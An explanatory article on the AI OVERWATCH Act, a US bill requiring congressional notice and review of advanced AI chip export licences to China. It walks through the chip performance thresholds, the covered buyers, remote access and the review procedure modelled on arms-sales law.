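# The AI OVERWATCH Act: Brian Mast's bill for congressional review of AI chip exports

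## Why the bill was written: chip exports to China and who decides on them

The AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) would require the US government to notify Congress before it licenses exports of advanced AI chips to China and a few other adversaries. Later versions of the bill also ban exports of the most powerful chips outright. In early December 2026 it was not yet law, but House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach a version of it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy bill that Congress passes every year. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, gave it on 3 December, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

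### What the chips do and why Chinese companies want them

An AI chip is a data-centre processor that carries out huge numbers of calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), and two American companies, Nvidia and AMD, design the leading ones. Developers need them both to train AI models and to run them. Training means passing vast datasets through a model while its internal settings adjust, and it can require many thousands of chips. Running a finished model, called inference, takes additional computing for every question a user asks. A company short of chips has to train smaller models or serve fewer customers.

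Chinese AI companies are short of advanced chips. According to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026), an analysis for the law and security site Lawfare, the larger problem is that Chinese factories cannot make enough of them. Chinese designs, such as Huawei's Ascend line, also lag behind Nvidia's, but this matters less. American firms have their designs made elsewhere, chiefly by TSMC in Taiwan, and American, Japanese and Dutch firms control the supply of chipmaking machinery.

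Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, calls this shortage "the central bottleneck preventing China from overtaking the United States in AI". Pottinger speaks as an advocate, but Alibaba's top AI scientist made a similar point at a Tsinghua University summit in January 2026. The scientist gave China at most a 20 percent chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years, and named the lack of computing power as the main constraint.

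### How an export licence works

US law treats these chips as dual-use goods, meaning civilian products that also have military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) governs such goods, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the licensing. BIS keeps a control list with technical thresholds. Exporters need a licence to ship a chip to China if it exceeds the thresholds, but often don't need one otherwise.

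The exporter applies to BIS, stating what it wants to ship, how much, to whom and for what use. BIS sends the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which recommend approval, refusal or approval with conditions. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an interagency body, the Operating Committee for Export Policy. A department that disagrees with the committee's decision can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president.

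Licensing decisions depend heavily on the default that BIS sets in its regulations for each class of goods and each destination. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the licence unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under "case-by-case review", they judge the application on its facts without that presumption. BIS can change a product's default by publishing a rule, and ECRA exempts these rules from most of the public-comment procedure that binds other agencies, so a short rule can open or close a market worth billions of dollars within weeks.

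Congress has no role in this process. The Constitution gives it the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, but it has delegated much of its power over exports to the executive branch, through four comprehensive dual-use statutes since 1949 by Khawam's count. Congress can amend those statutes, and its committees can hold hearings and request documents. But BIS does not have to notify Congress before licensing a shipment of AI chips to China, or wait for a response. The Arms Export Control Act (AECA) of 1976 requires the government to do both for major arms sales.

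### From the H20 ban to the H200 rule

The United States first imposed export controls on advanced AI chips for China in 2022 and tightened them afterwards (Reuters, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia then designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to fall just under the thresholds. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, officials were still arguing over whether to block its export too.

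In April 2025 the administration announced that it would ban H20 sales to China, but it reversed itself in July. The Chinese government then told Chinese companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. Khawam thinks the government more likely wanted to shelter domestic chipmakers from competition and to press for something better than the H20.

In December 2025, after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200. The permission also covered a comparable AMD chip, the MI325X. Both are far more powerful than the H20. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months for a looser policy.

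In return, the US Treasury would collect 25 percent on the sales. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes an arrangement that routed the chips through the United States on their way to China so that the government could charge a tariff on them. The Constitution forbids duties on exports, but a charge on chips arriving from abroad is, at least in form, a duty on imports. Critics have still questioned whether the charge is legal.

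David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, provided the rationale for the change. He argued that strict controls had backfired by depriving American companies of revenue and leaving the Chinese market to domestic suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon. He preferred that Chinese AI run on American chips, because this would preserve American leverage and weaken the incentive to build replacements.

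The Chinese government's actions don't fit the last part of that theory well. When the H200 became available, officials held emergency meetings and told the big technology companies to pause their orders. They later gave some companies conditional approval to import it, while reportedly requiring them to buy domestic chips as well. In January 2026 Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media that China was importing chips "to catch up better". Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calls the delays "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because Chinese firms need the computing power so badly. He may well be right, but a government that wants American chips as a stopgap is still building up its own industry, and the sales would help it get by until that industry is ready. This objection doesn't affect Sacks's point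 about lost revenue.

BIS wrote the December decision into regulation in January 2026. Under the new rule (the "H200 rule"), licence applications to export H200-class chips to China are reviewed case by case instead of being presumptively denied, provided several conditions are met. The chips must fall under a performance ceiling that admits the H200 and the MI325X but excludes Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the Chinese customer runs robust checks on its own customers to prevent the Chinese military from gaining access to the chips. These checks matter because several of the likely buyers are cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Total shipments of each chip to China may not exceed half of that chip's sales in the United States.

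The cap keeps American buyers ahead of Chinese ones in total, but Khawam estimates that half of US sales is still nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips. That is about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026, so the cap would have allowed China's supply of new chips to roughly triple. By Khawam's estimate, 900,000 chips would be enough to train models that match or surpass the American frontier systems of early 2026.

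The customer checks are more doubtful. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, found that the certifications face "significant verification challenges" because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China, and the most likely buyers have documented ties to the Chinese military. The US Defense Department lists Tencent, an obvious customer, as a "Chinese Military Company". McGuire concluded that no policy that allows AI chip sales to China can be permissive, enforceable and safe at once, and that the only sensible policy is to sell none. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the conditions to Congress in February 2026, saying that Nvidia "must live with" them.

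Exports stayed far below the cap for most of the year because both governments held up shipments. Reuters reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-family chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not say why or for how long.

That same week in November, BIS tightened the rules. Chinese companies had been able to use advanced chips without importing them, by renting time on machines in third countries. A new rule addressed this, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, from 19 November,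 advanced chips need a licence if they are for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. In about nineteen months, the executive branch had tightened its policy, loosened it, loosened it much further and tightened it again, all without needing a vote in Congress.

### The GAIN AI Act

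Some members of Congress had tried to limit chip exports by statute before the H200 decision. The GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed, would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before exporting to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included the measure in its defence bill, which it passed in October 2025. *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (Ripon Advance, 2025) gives the vote as 77 to 20. The White House and Nvidia lobbied against the chip measure, and congressional negotiators left it out of the final defence bill.

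Banks has since described the GAIN AI Act as a partial success. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) states that the H200 rule incorporated the act's "core principles". The claim has some basis, since the rule ties exports to domestic sales. But the GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers priority by law, whereas BIS can rewrite its rule whenever the administration's policy changes.

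Trump signed the defence bill on 18 December 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). Representative Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in the House the same day.

### Mast's committee and the December bill

Mast, a Florida Republican, chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and that post strongly influenced the bill's design. House rules assign export controls to the committee. It also handles arms sales, because they are an instrument of foreign policy and the State Department manages them. The members who are notified of missile sales therefore also oversee BIS, and they could see firsthand that they had a formal role in arms sales but none in the exports BIS controls.

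In the Senate, by contrast, the Foreign Relations Committee handles arms sales, while the Banking Committee, which Scott chairs, handles dual-use exports. The December text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), would therefore send chip notices to House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking. This division also helps explain why the Senate leadership needed Scott's consent a year later. Scott had not signalled support for the chip measures until that week, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

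Six Republicans joined Mast as original cosponsors, and nearly all the House posts that deal with China, intelligence or export controls were among them:

- John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on China
- Rick Crawford, chairman of the Intelligence Committee
- Darin LaHood, chairman of the Intelligence subcommittee on the National Security Agency and cyber matters
- Bill Huizenga, chairman of the Foreign Affairs subcommittee that oversees export controls (its title refers to South and Central Asia)
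- Young Kim, chairwoman of the Foreign Affairs subcommittee on East Asia and the Pacific
- Keith Self, chairman of the Foreign Affairs subcommittee on Europe

Mast announced the bill on 19 December. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) says that "technologies that shift military power require congressional oversight". The argument is based on an analogy with foreign arms sales, which Congress has reviewed since 1976 because weapons change what another country's forces can do. On this view, advanced chips now do the same, since the processors that train a commercial model can also serve military targeting, mass surveillance or cyber operations. Congress should therefore see a chip sale to an adversary before it happens and have the chance to block it.

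The analogy to arms sales is loose. A missile has one use, and its buyer is usually a foreign government, whereas an H200 goes to a company that may use it for a shopping assistant. Someone has to assess whether the chip could also have a military use. Under the December text, the Commerce Department's BIS would have to certify with each notice that it has verifiable and enforceable means of keeping the chips from supporting a hostile military or intelligence service. It would also have to certify that the sale will not leave American customers short, the same concern that is behind the GAIN AI Act.

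Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) reported the bill as a reaction to the H200 decision, and the order of events supports that. Mast was responding to the December 2025 announcement; BIS did not publish the H200 rule until the following month. One passage of the December text addresses the administration's reasoning. Before BIS could license any covered sale, the government would have to send Congress a national security strategy. In it, the Director of National Intelligence would have to determine whether the Chinese Communist Party would stop or reduce its efforts to make its own chips if Chinese companies could buy American ones, as Sacks theorized.

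Several of the sponsors already opposed the sales. Crawford said that the United States must "starve China of the compute they need to compete", and Self that the chips "should and will stay in the United States". The bill they sponsored in December was less restrictive. It would freeze licences until the strategy was ready, but it would not otherwise ban any chip. The administration would still decide on each sale unless Congress passed a resolution to stop it.

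## Which chips, buyers and countries the bill covers

The sponsors have rewritten the bill several times, and the biggest change concerns the most powerful chips. The December 2025 text had a single class, covered chips, which BIS could still license for China after notifying Congress. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee added a class of restricted chips, for which BIS would have to refuse every licence. In April Banks introduced a Senate bill with the same two classes, S. 4456 (the "Senate text"). In June Mast proposed adding the same chip definitions to the House defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The defence-bill text that congressional leaders backed in early December also bans the most powerful chips, but for a shorter time.

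| | December text (2025) | Committee and Senate texts (2026) | Defence-bill text, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful chips | BIS may license them after notice to Congress | BIS must refuse every licence, with no end date | BIS must refuse licences for at least 18 months |
| Countries | China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Venezuela | The first five, plus arms-embargoed countries that the Secretary of State designates | China and other "countries of concern" |
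| Earliest change to the chip limits | 18 months after the strategy | 24 months after the strategy | Unclear; the ban runs at least 18 months |
| Renting chips abroad | Not controlled | Not controlled | New language aimed at it |

### How the bill measures a chip

The bill borrows two measures from BIS's control list. Total processing performance (TPP) combines the number of operations a chip can perform with the length of the numbers it works on:

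TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition separately, which is why the formula includes a 2. Their advertised figures already include that doubling, so they only need to be multiplied by the bit length. If a chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Chipmakers also advertise a faster "sparse" rate, which the chip reaches by skipping zeros in the data, but the export rules use the ordinary "dense" rate.

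The other measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and the rules count all of a package's logic dies that use modern, non-planar transistors. If the rules limited only TPP, a buyer could avoid them by replacing one large chip with several small ones. The density limits cover small chips that have a lot of computing power for their size.

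### Covered chips

In both the December text and the Senate text, a data-centre chip is covered if it falls under control-list number 3A090, which is for chips, or 4A090, which is for computers that contain them. The same goes for related control-list numbers and for products that are "functionally equivalent or substantially similar". A chip is also covered if it reaches any one of these limits:

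- a TPP of 4,800
- a TPP of 2,400 and a performance density of 1.6
- a TPP of 1,600 and a performance density of 3.2
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second (GB/s), interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 GB/s, or 1,700 GB/s for the two combined

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read from and write to its memory. It matters most for inference, because a language model has to read its internal settings from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer. A chip that calculates slowly but has fast memory can still serve many users. Interconnect bandwidth is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters when thousands of chips train one model.

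The bill would still cover a chip that BIS dropped from 3A090 if the chip met one of the numerical limits. If BIS broadened 3A090, the bill would cover the added chips too.

A server that contains a covered chip also counts as a covered chip. The main exclusion is for chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card, for example, has a TPP of about 6,700, above the limit of 4,800, but the bill would leave it to BIS's ordinary rules. The exclusion depends on the maker's design and marketing, so a gaming card would stay outside the bill even if a Chinese company installed it in a data centre. The Senate text also excludes central processing units, the general-purpose processors in every server, presumably because some have enough bandwidth to exceed the limits.

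### Restricted chips and the date rule

Under the Senate text, a covered chip is restricted if it meets any of three conditions. The first is a TPP of at least 21,000. The second is a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 21. The third is that its maker first marketed it after 1 January 2026 and it reaches one of the three processing limits for covered chips.

The date rule is a response to the H20, which Nvidia designed to fit under earlier export limits. With only a fixed ceiling of 21,000, Nvidia could do the same again and bring out a new chip at 20,900. The date rule lowers the ceiling for new products to 4,800, or less for dense chips. A maker can still sell its older chips, subject to review, but gains nothing by designing a new one to fit between the two limits.

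A 2027 chip with a TPP of 6,000 would therefore be banned, while BIS could still license the H200, which is more than twice as powerful. The drafters seem to have accepted this oddity to get a rule that is hard to design around. The best chip a Chinese customer could legally buy would also get older every year.

Sources differ on how long the ban lasts. The Senate text gives it no expiry date. A press report that Banks's office reposted as *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) describes negotiators cutting the ban from two years to 18 months. The "two years" probably refers to the Senate text's 24-month freeze on changing the limits, since nothing else in that text lasts two years. A July summary from the Office of Senator Jim Banks likewise describes a ban extended "for 18 months", whereas Faisal describes the ban in the December agreement as lasting "at least" 18 months. If the ban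 itself expires, Blackwell sales automatically return to BIS's discretion, but if only the freeze expires, the ban continues until BIS raises the limits.

### Testing four chips

Makers' published specifications are enough to classify most chips. Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200 at the sparse rate, so the dense rate is half that, or 1,979 trillion. Multiplying 1,979 by the bit length, 8, gives a TPP of 15,832. The chip performs half as many 16-bit operations per second, so multiplying that rate by 16 gives the same TPP. Dividing the TPP by the die area of 814 square millimetres gives a performance density of about 19.4.

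The table applies the same arithmetic to three other chips. Nvidia marketed the H20 only in China, and the chip's figures come from trade press reports on Nvidia's material for Chinese customers. The densities for the AMD chip and the B200, a Blackwell chip, use third-party estimates of die area.

| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Class in the Senate text |
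|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Covered |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | about 9 | 6,000 | Covered |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 22 | about 8,000 | Restricted |

Two existing products fall just under the limits for restricted chips. The MI325X is only 81 points below 21,000, and the H200's density is a little under 21. The drafters evidently chose limits that would keep both chips eligible for review and ban the next generation. The H200 rule sets its cutoff in the same place.

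The H20 is the closest case. Khawam thought the chip would likely escape the processing limits but might still be covered because of its memory bandwidth, and its specifications support this. Its TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 limit, and its density of 2.9 is below the 3.2 limit for chips with a TPP of at least 1,600. But its memory bandwidth is almost three times the 1,400 GB/s limit, which alone makes it a covered chip. BIS would have to notify Congress before licensing an H20, just as it would for an H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP.

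The date rule uses only the processing limits and omits the bandwidth ones, which leaves a gap despite Khawam's claim that "future chips cannot be designed around the rules". If Nvidia released a chip in 2027 with the H20's modest processing power and even faster memory, it would be covered but not restricted, so BIS could license it after notifying Congress. Such a chip could be good for running a large model, though it would be poorly suited to training one.

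The December text would treat three of these chips the same way because its limits for covered chips are identical. The B200 is the exception because that text has no restricted class, so BIS could have licensed Blackwell chips for China unless Congress blocked the sale.

### Buyers and countries

The bill would require a licence for any covered chip that goes to an entity in a country of concern. It would also require one for buyers located elsewhere if they or their ultimate parent company have their headquarters in such a country. The requirement would cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. BIS could not issue a general licence, a standing permission for a whole category of exports, so each exporter would have to apply.

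Because the test is based partly on where a company has its headquarters, the bill would cover Alibaba, whose parent company is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but runs its business from Hangzhou. It would also cover any Alibaba subsidiary that buys chips for a data centre in Malaysia. An American company's data centre in Shanghai would need a licence too, because of its location. A Singaporean company with large Chinese shareholders would pass the test as long as neither it nor its ultimate parent had its headquarters in a country of concern.

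This part of the bill mostly puts existing policy into statute. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that exporters need licences to send advanced chips to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, even outside China. According to Tolomia (2026), BIS said the guidance clarified requirements in force since 2023. BIS could drop those requirements by regulation now, but not if the bill became law.

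The list of countries has changed once. The December text included Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros", which was out of date within weeks because US forces captured Maduro in January 2026. The committee text removed Venezuela and instead would let the Secretary of State designate any country in BIS's Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Venezuela is in that group, so the Secretary could add it back. The Senate text uses the D:5 list as it stood on 1 January 2026 and requires a public notice of each designation. Unless the Secretary designated Belarus or Myanmar, which are both in the group, buyers there would fall under BIS's ordinary rules.

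### Renting chips in a third country

Chinese companies can also rent time on chips in third countries. In November 2026, *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (International Business Times, 2026) reported growing demand for such arrangements as a crackdown approached. Megaspeed International, a data-centre operator with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling this kind of access to Chinese customers (McQue, 2026, *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*).

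Neither the December text nor the Senate text would require a licence for renting out computing power. Both control exports, re-exports and transfers. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, cloud companies have worked for nearly twenty years on the understanding that renting out computing power is none of these. If Alibaba's subsidiary bought Blackwell chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, the bill would apply. But if a Malaysian company bought the chips and rented them to Alibaba, the buyer would be Malaysian and would keep the chips. The December text requires the government's strategy to address remote access, and both texts mention it in the security standards for trusted American companies.

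Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, proposed a separate bill on renting, the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which would amend ECRA to bring remote access under export controls. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025) describes the bill as concerning users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, a list that leaves out Cuba. The House passed its own version on 12 January 2026. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, that version would authorise controls on remote access where use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. It would not oblige the government to use this power in any particular case.

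The defence-bill text addresses remote access to chips, but its reach is uncertain. According to a summary from Banks's office, the July version would require the Commerce Department to certify that an export would not "facilitate remote access by unauthorized parties" before licensing less advanced chips. This would do little about Chinese companies using a Malaysian data centre, because no one would be applying for a licence to sell to China. By December the measure included language, supported by McCormick, that Faisal describes as targeting Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. Leaders had not released the wording as of 4 December. If the wording follows the House-passed bill, BIS would gain firmer legal authority for the remote-access rule it issued in November, but a later administration could still withdraw that rule.

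### Existing licences, the strategy and the freeze

The December and Senate texts would both cancel every existing licence for covered chips to these buyers on the day the bill became law. BIS would then have to refuse all new applications until 14 days after the government sent Congress a strategy. In the December text, this is a national security strategy, mainly about the effects of chip exports. In the later texts, it becomes the "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", a broader plan for winning the AI race, with recommended policy changes and an assessment of Chinese chip production in 2026 and 2027. It would still have to address whether access to American chips would lead China to make fewer of its own.

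Neither text gives the strategy a deadline, and the Commerce Department would lead the drafting. An administration eager to sell could therefore end the freeze within weeks by finishing a short document, while one that opposed sales could keep even the H20 out of China by never finishing it. Congress would receive the strategy but could not reject it as inadequate.

The Senate text also requires BIS to refuse each application within one business day during the freeze, so exporters could not have applications waiting when it ended. They would have to apply again afterwards, and BIS would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice. The earliest licence would therefore come 44 days after the strategy. In July, Banks's office listed the strategy among the key provisions of the defence-bill text, but not the cancellation of existing licences or the temporary refusals. If negotiators removed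 those two provisions, the H200 licences that BIS has already granted would remain valid.

Under the December text, BIS could revise the chip limits 18 months after submitting the strategy, with a majority vote of the interagency Operating Committee for Export Policy. The Senate text extends the wait to 24 months and also requires BIS to find no harm to national security, consult the congressional committees 30 days ahead and update the strategy. Even if the bill became law in December 2026 and BIS submitted the strategy that month, the Senate text would keep the limits in place until December 2028, a month before Trump's term ends.

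### The exemption for trusted American companies

The bill would loosen controls in one respect. American cloud companies often need licences to install advanced chips in their own data centres abroad, sometimes even in allied countries. The bill would exempt a "trusted United States person" from those licences. Khawam names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle as likely candidates, and thinks the exemption is meant to keep other countries using American rather than Chinese technology.

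The trusted company or its subsidiary would have to keep ownership and control of the chips. The December text allows the chips in any country that is not a country of concern. The Senate text is stricter and rules out Hong Kong, Macau and every country in the D:5 group, whether or not the Secretary of State has designated it.

BIS would have 90 days to write the standards for trusted status. To qualify, a company could not place most of its computing power, measured by TPP, outside the United States, and it would have to pass annual audits or attest that it complied. Owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company. The December text could be read as applying that cap to each owner separately, so that several Chinese investors might hold 9 percent each. The Senate text prevents this by capping their "aggregate" share, and it adds a duty to check customers'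 identities.

Restricted chips also qualify, because the Senate text defines them as a subset of covered chips. If Microsoft obtained trusted status, it could install Blackwell chips in its own data centre in the United Arab Emirates without the usual licence. Whether it could then rent them to a Chinese company would depend on how BIS wrote the standards for customer checks and remote access, and on any separate controls on renting.

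## How Congress would review a licence, and the arms-sales law it copies

Suppose the bill is law, the government has sent Congress its strategy, the freeze is over, and Nvidia applies to sell 50,000 H200s to Alibaba. BIS and the Departments of State, Defense and Energy would consider the application much as they do now. If they wanted to approve it, BIS would have to send the file to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee, then wait at least 30 days before issuing the licence.

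### What BIS would have to send

The December text requires BIS to give the committees a copy of the application, including:

- the number of chips and their technical specifications
- the end user
- every condition on the licence
- three certifications, with the analyses behind them
- an assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI, including the US share of the world market for AI models, cloud services and chips

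An administration that wants to sell could use the market-share assessment to argue, as Sacks does, that exports keep Chinese companies using American chips. But the Director of National Intelligence could attach a different assessment, so the committees might learn that the intelligence agencies disagreed.

The first certification is that the safeguards on the sale ensure the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support a hostile country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. BIS must also certify that the sale will not leave American customers short of chips or reduce the American lead in total installed computing power. The Senate text also requires BIS to certify that the sale will not harm national security, and to send the proposed licence as well as the application.

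The later texts double the wait to 60 days in summer, when Congress takes its longest recess. The longer wait applies to notices sent from 10 July to 7 September, so BIS could avoid it by sending its notices in early July. If it sent a notice on 9 July, it could issue the licence on 8 August, but if it sent the notice a day later, it would have to wait until 8 September. None of the texts makes a similar allowance for the Christmas recess.

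### Could BIS truthfully certify a sale to a Chinese company?

For a large Chinese cloud company, the first certification would be very hard to make honestly. It covers indirect support as well as past conduct, which no licence condition can change. A company that hosted a police database could fail on surveillance alone. The Senate text also requires BIS to certify that the US government has "no information indicating" such support. Tencent's place on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies would seem to rule that out. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) quotes Mast calling both Tencent and Alibaba "Chinese military companies".

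BIS would also have to explain how the licence conditions deal with any law that obliges companies to help the security services, such as China's 2017 National Intelligence Law. Alibaba could promise Nvidia by contract that it would keep the chips away from the military, but it would still have to obey Chinese law.

The supply certification differs between the December and Senate texts. In the December text, BIS must certify that there are enough major components, such as high-bandwidth memory, to meet "the entirety of the demand" from American customers. That would be false whenever American buyers were waiting for chips. The H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips use the same type of memory, so making H200s for export could reduce the supply for chips Americans want, even if no American wanted the H200s. The Senate text drops the "entirety" wording and requires only that the sale not harm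 the US defence industrial base, including the availability of chips and components.

Read literally, BIS could never make the third certification. Let *U* be the computing power installed in the United States and *C* the amount in China. A sale that adds *x* to China's total reduces the American lead whether BIS measures it as a difference or as a ratio:

U − (C + x) < U − C, and U ÷ (C + x) < U ÷ C

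If American customers would otherwise have bought the chips, the difference shrinks by 2*x*, because the United States loses what China gains.

BIS could argue that the sale makes no difference because Alibaba would otherwise install the same amount of computing power from Huawei. Supply figures make that implausible for now. Feith (2026), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. BIS could make a better argument that one sale is too small to matter. The same estimate puts US production in 2026 at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents (the B300 is a Blackwell chip), so 50,000 H200s would be a tiny amount by comparison.

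But BIS would certify each licence separately, and none of these texts requires it to add up the totals. Sixty sales of this size would total three million H200s. *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), a summary by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites Chris McGuire's estimate that this many chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028 or 2029. The H200 rule's cap would limit sales to well below that number, but only as long as BIS kept it.

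The certifications could restrain sales more than any vote in Congress, because BIS cannot issue a licence without them. An official who refuses to sign a false one can stop a sale even if Congress does nothing. But the bill sets no penalty for a bad certification, and ECRA shields BIS's decisions from most court challenges. Knowingly lying in a document that the law requires officials to send Congress is a crime, but the Justice Department would have to prosecute, and most of these certifications are predictions that are hard to prove dishonest.

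Administrations have signed doubtful certifications before. In September 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified that Saudi Arabia was working to reduce civilian casualties in Yemen, a month after a Saudi-led airstrike hit a school bus and killed dozens of children. The certification allowed American refuelling of Saudi aircraft to continue.

The version that Banks got into the Senate's defence bill in July has easier certifications. Those listed by his office include one that the export will not "violate existing end user or use controls", but not the test of whether the buyer has ever supported the Chinese military. BIS writes those controls, so it would largely be certifying that a sale followed its own rules. The Defense Department's list doesn't ban exports by itself, so even a sale to Tencent might pass. BIS would also have to certify that the sale will not divert factory time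 needed to make chips for American customers.

### The vote and its calendar

Under the December text, Congress could stop the sale to Alibaba by enacting a joint resolution of disapproval within the 30 days. Like a bill, a joint resolution has to pass both chambers and go to the president. If the president vetoes it, Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes.

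To speed this up, the December text borrows the Senate's rules for arms sales from section 601(b) of a 1976 law. If a committee has not reported a resolution within ten days, a senator who supports it can move to take it away from the committee. Debate is limited, so opponents cannot filibuster. The House procedure is much weaker because a resolution has priority on the floor only after the committee has reported it, so the chairman of House Foreign Affairs could block one by not acting on it.

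Even with these rules the timetable is very tight, because the Constitution gives the president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto. That works out at 11 or 12 calendar days. If the Senate committee sat on the resolution and the president used all the time available, the calendar would look like this:

| Day | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 | The committees receive the notice and a senator introduces a resolution |
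| 10 | The Senate committee's time runs out |
| 10–16 | Both chambers pass the resolution and send it to the president |
| 27 or 28 | The president vetoes it |
| 29 | Last day for both chambers to override the veto |
| 30 | BIS may issue the licence |

Congress has not worked at this speed on arms sales. In 2019 the Senate passed resolutions against sales to Saudi Arabia and its partners on 20 June, and the House passed three of them on 17 July. Trump vetoed those three on 24 July, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes on 29 July, 39 days after its first vote.

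A joint resolution is law whenever Congress enacts it, so one that passed after the deadline, say on day 40, could still prohibit any shipments that had not left. By then, though, BIS could have issued the licence and Nvidia could have delivered the chips.

This also explains why Congress loses less than it might seem to under the Senate text, which has no joint-resolution clause. Congress can always pass a law to stop a sale, and if the president is opposed, it will need 67 senators to override a veto anyway, more than the 60 needed to end a filibuster. But Congress would lose the guaranteed vote. Under the December text, one senator could force a recorded vote on selling chips to China, which the majority leader could prevent under the Senate text by never scheduling it.

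As Khawam describes it, the committee text kept the joint resolution and added the longer summer wait. Mast's June amendment to the House defence bill also keeps the joint resolution but leaves out the fast-track rules. It allows a resolution to name only the buyer and the number and type of chips, presumably to keep other licensing details confidential. In what looks like a drafting mistake, the amendment makes BIS wait 60 days after a summer notice but still gives Congress only 30 days to enact its resolution. For a notice sent on 10 July, Congress's deadline would pass in early August, a month before BIS could issue the licence.

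The House and Senate defence bills are H.R. 8800 and S. 4784, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). Congressional leaders were still combining them in early December. Faisal reports that the agreed version would give Congress 30 days to block licences for chips below the Blackwell level. If the provision allows a joint resolution with fast-track rules, senators would regain the guaranteed vote. If it requires only notice and a waiting period, Congress would have 30 days to pass an ordinary law.

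### How closely the bill follows arms-sales review

FDD Action (2026) says the bill applies "the same oversight process used since 1976 for arms sales". That process comes from section 36 of the AECA, which covers both sales by the US government and licences for private companies to export weapons. The licensing process is the closer model for chips. The bill differs from section 36 in several ways, some of which make the bill stricter.

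| | AECA section 36 | December text | Senate text | Mast's June amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait after notice | 30 days, or 15 for close allies | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | 30 days, or 60 in summer |
| Sales covered | Those above a set value | All | All | All |
| Joint-resolution clause | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
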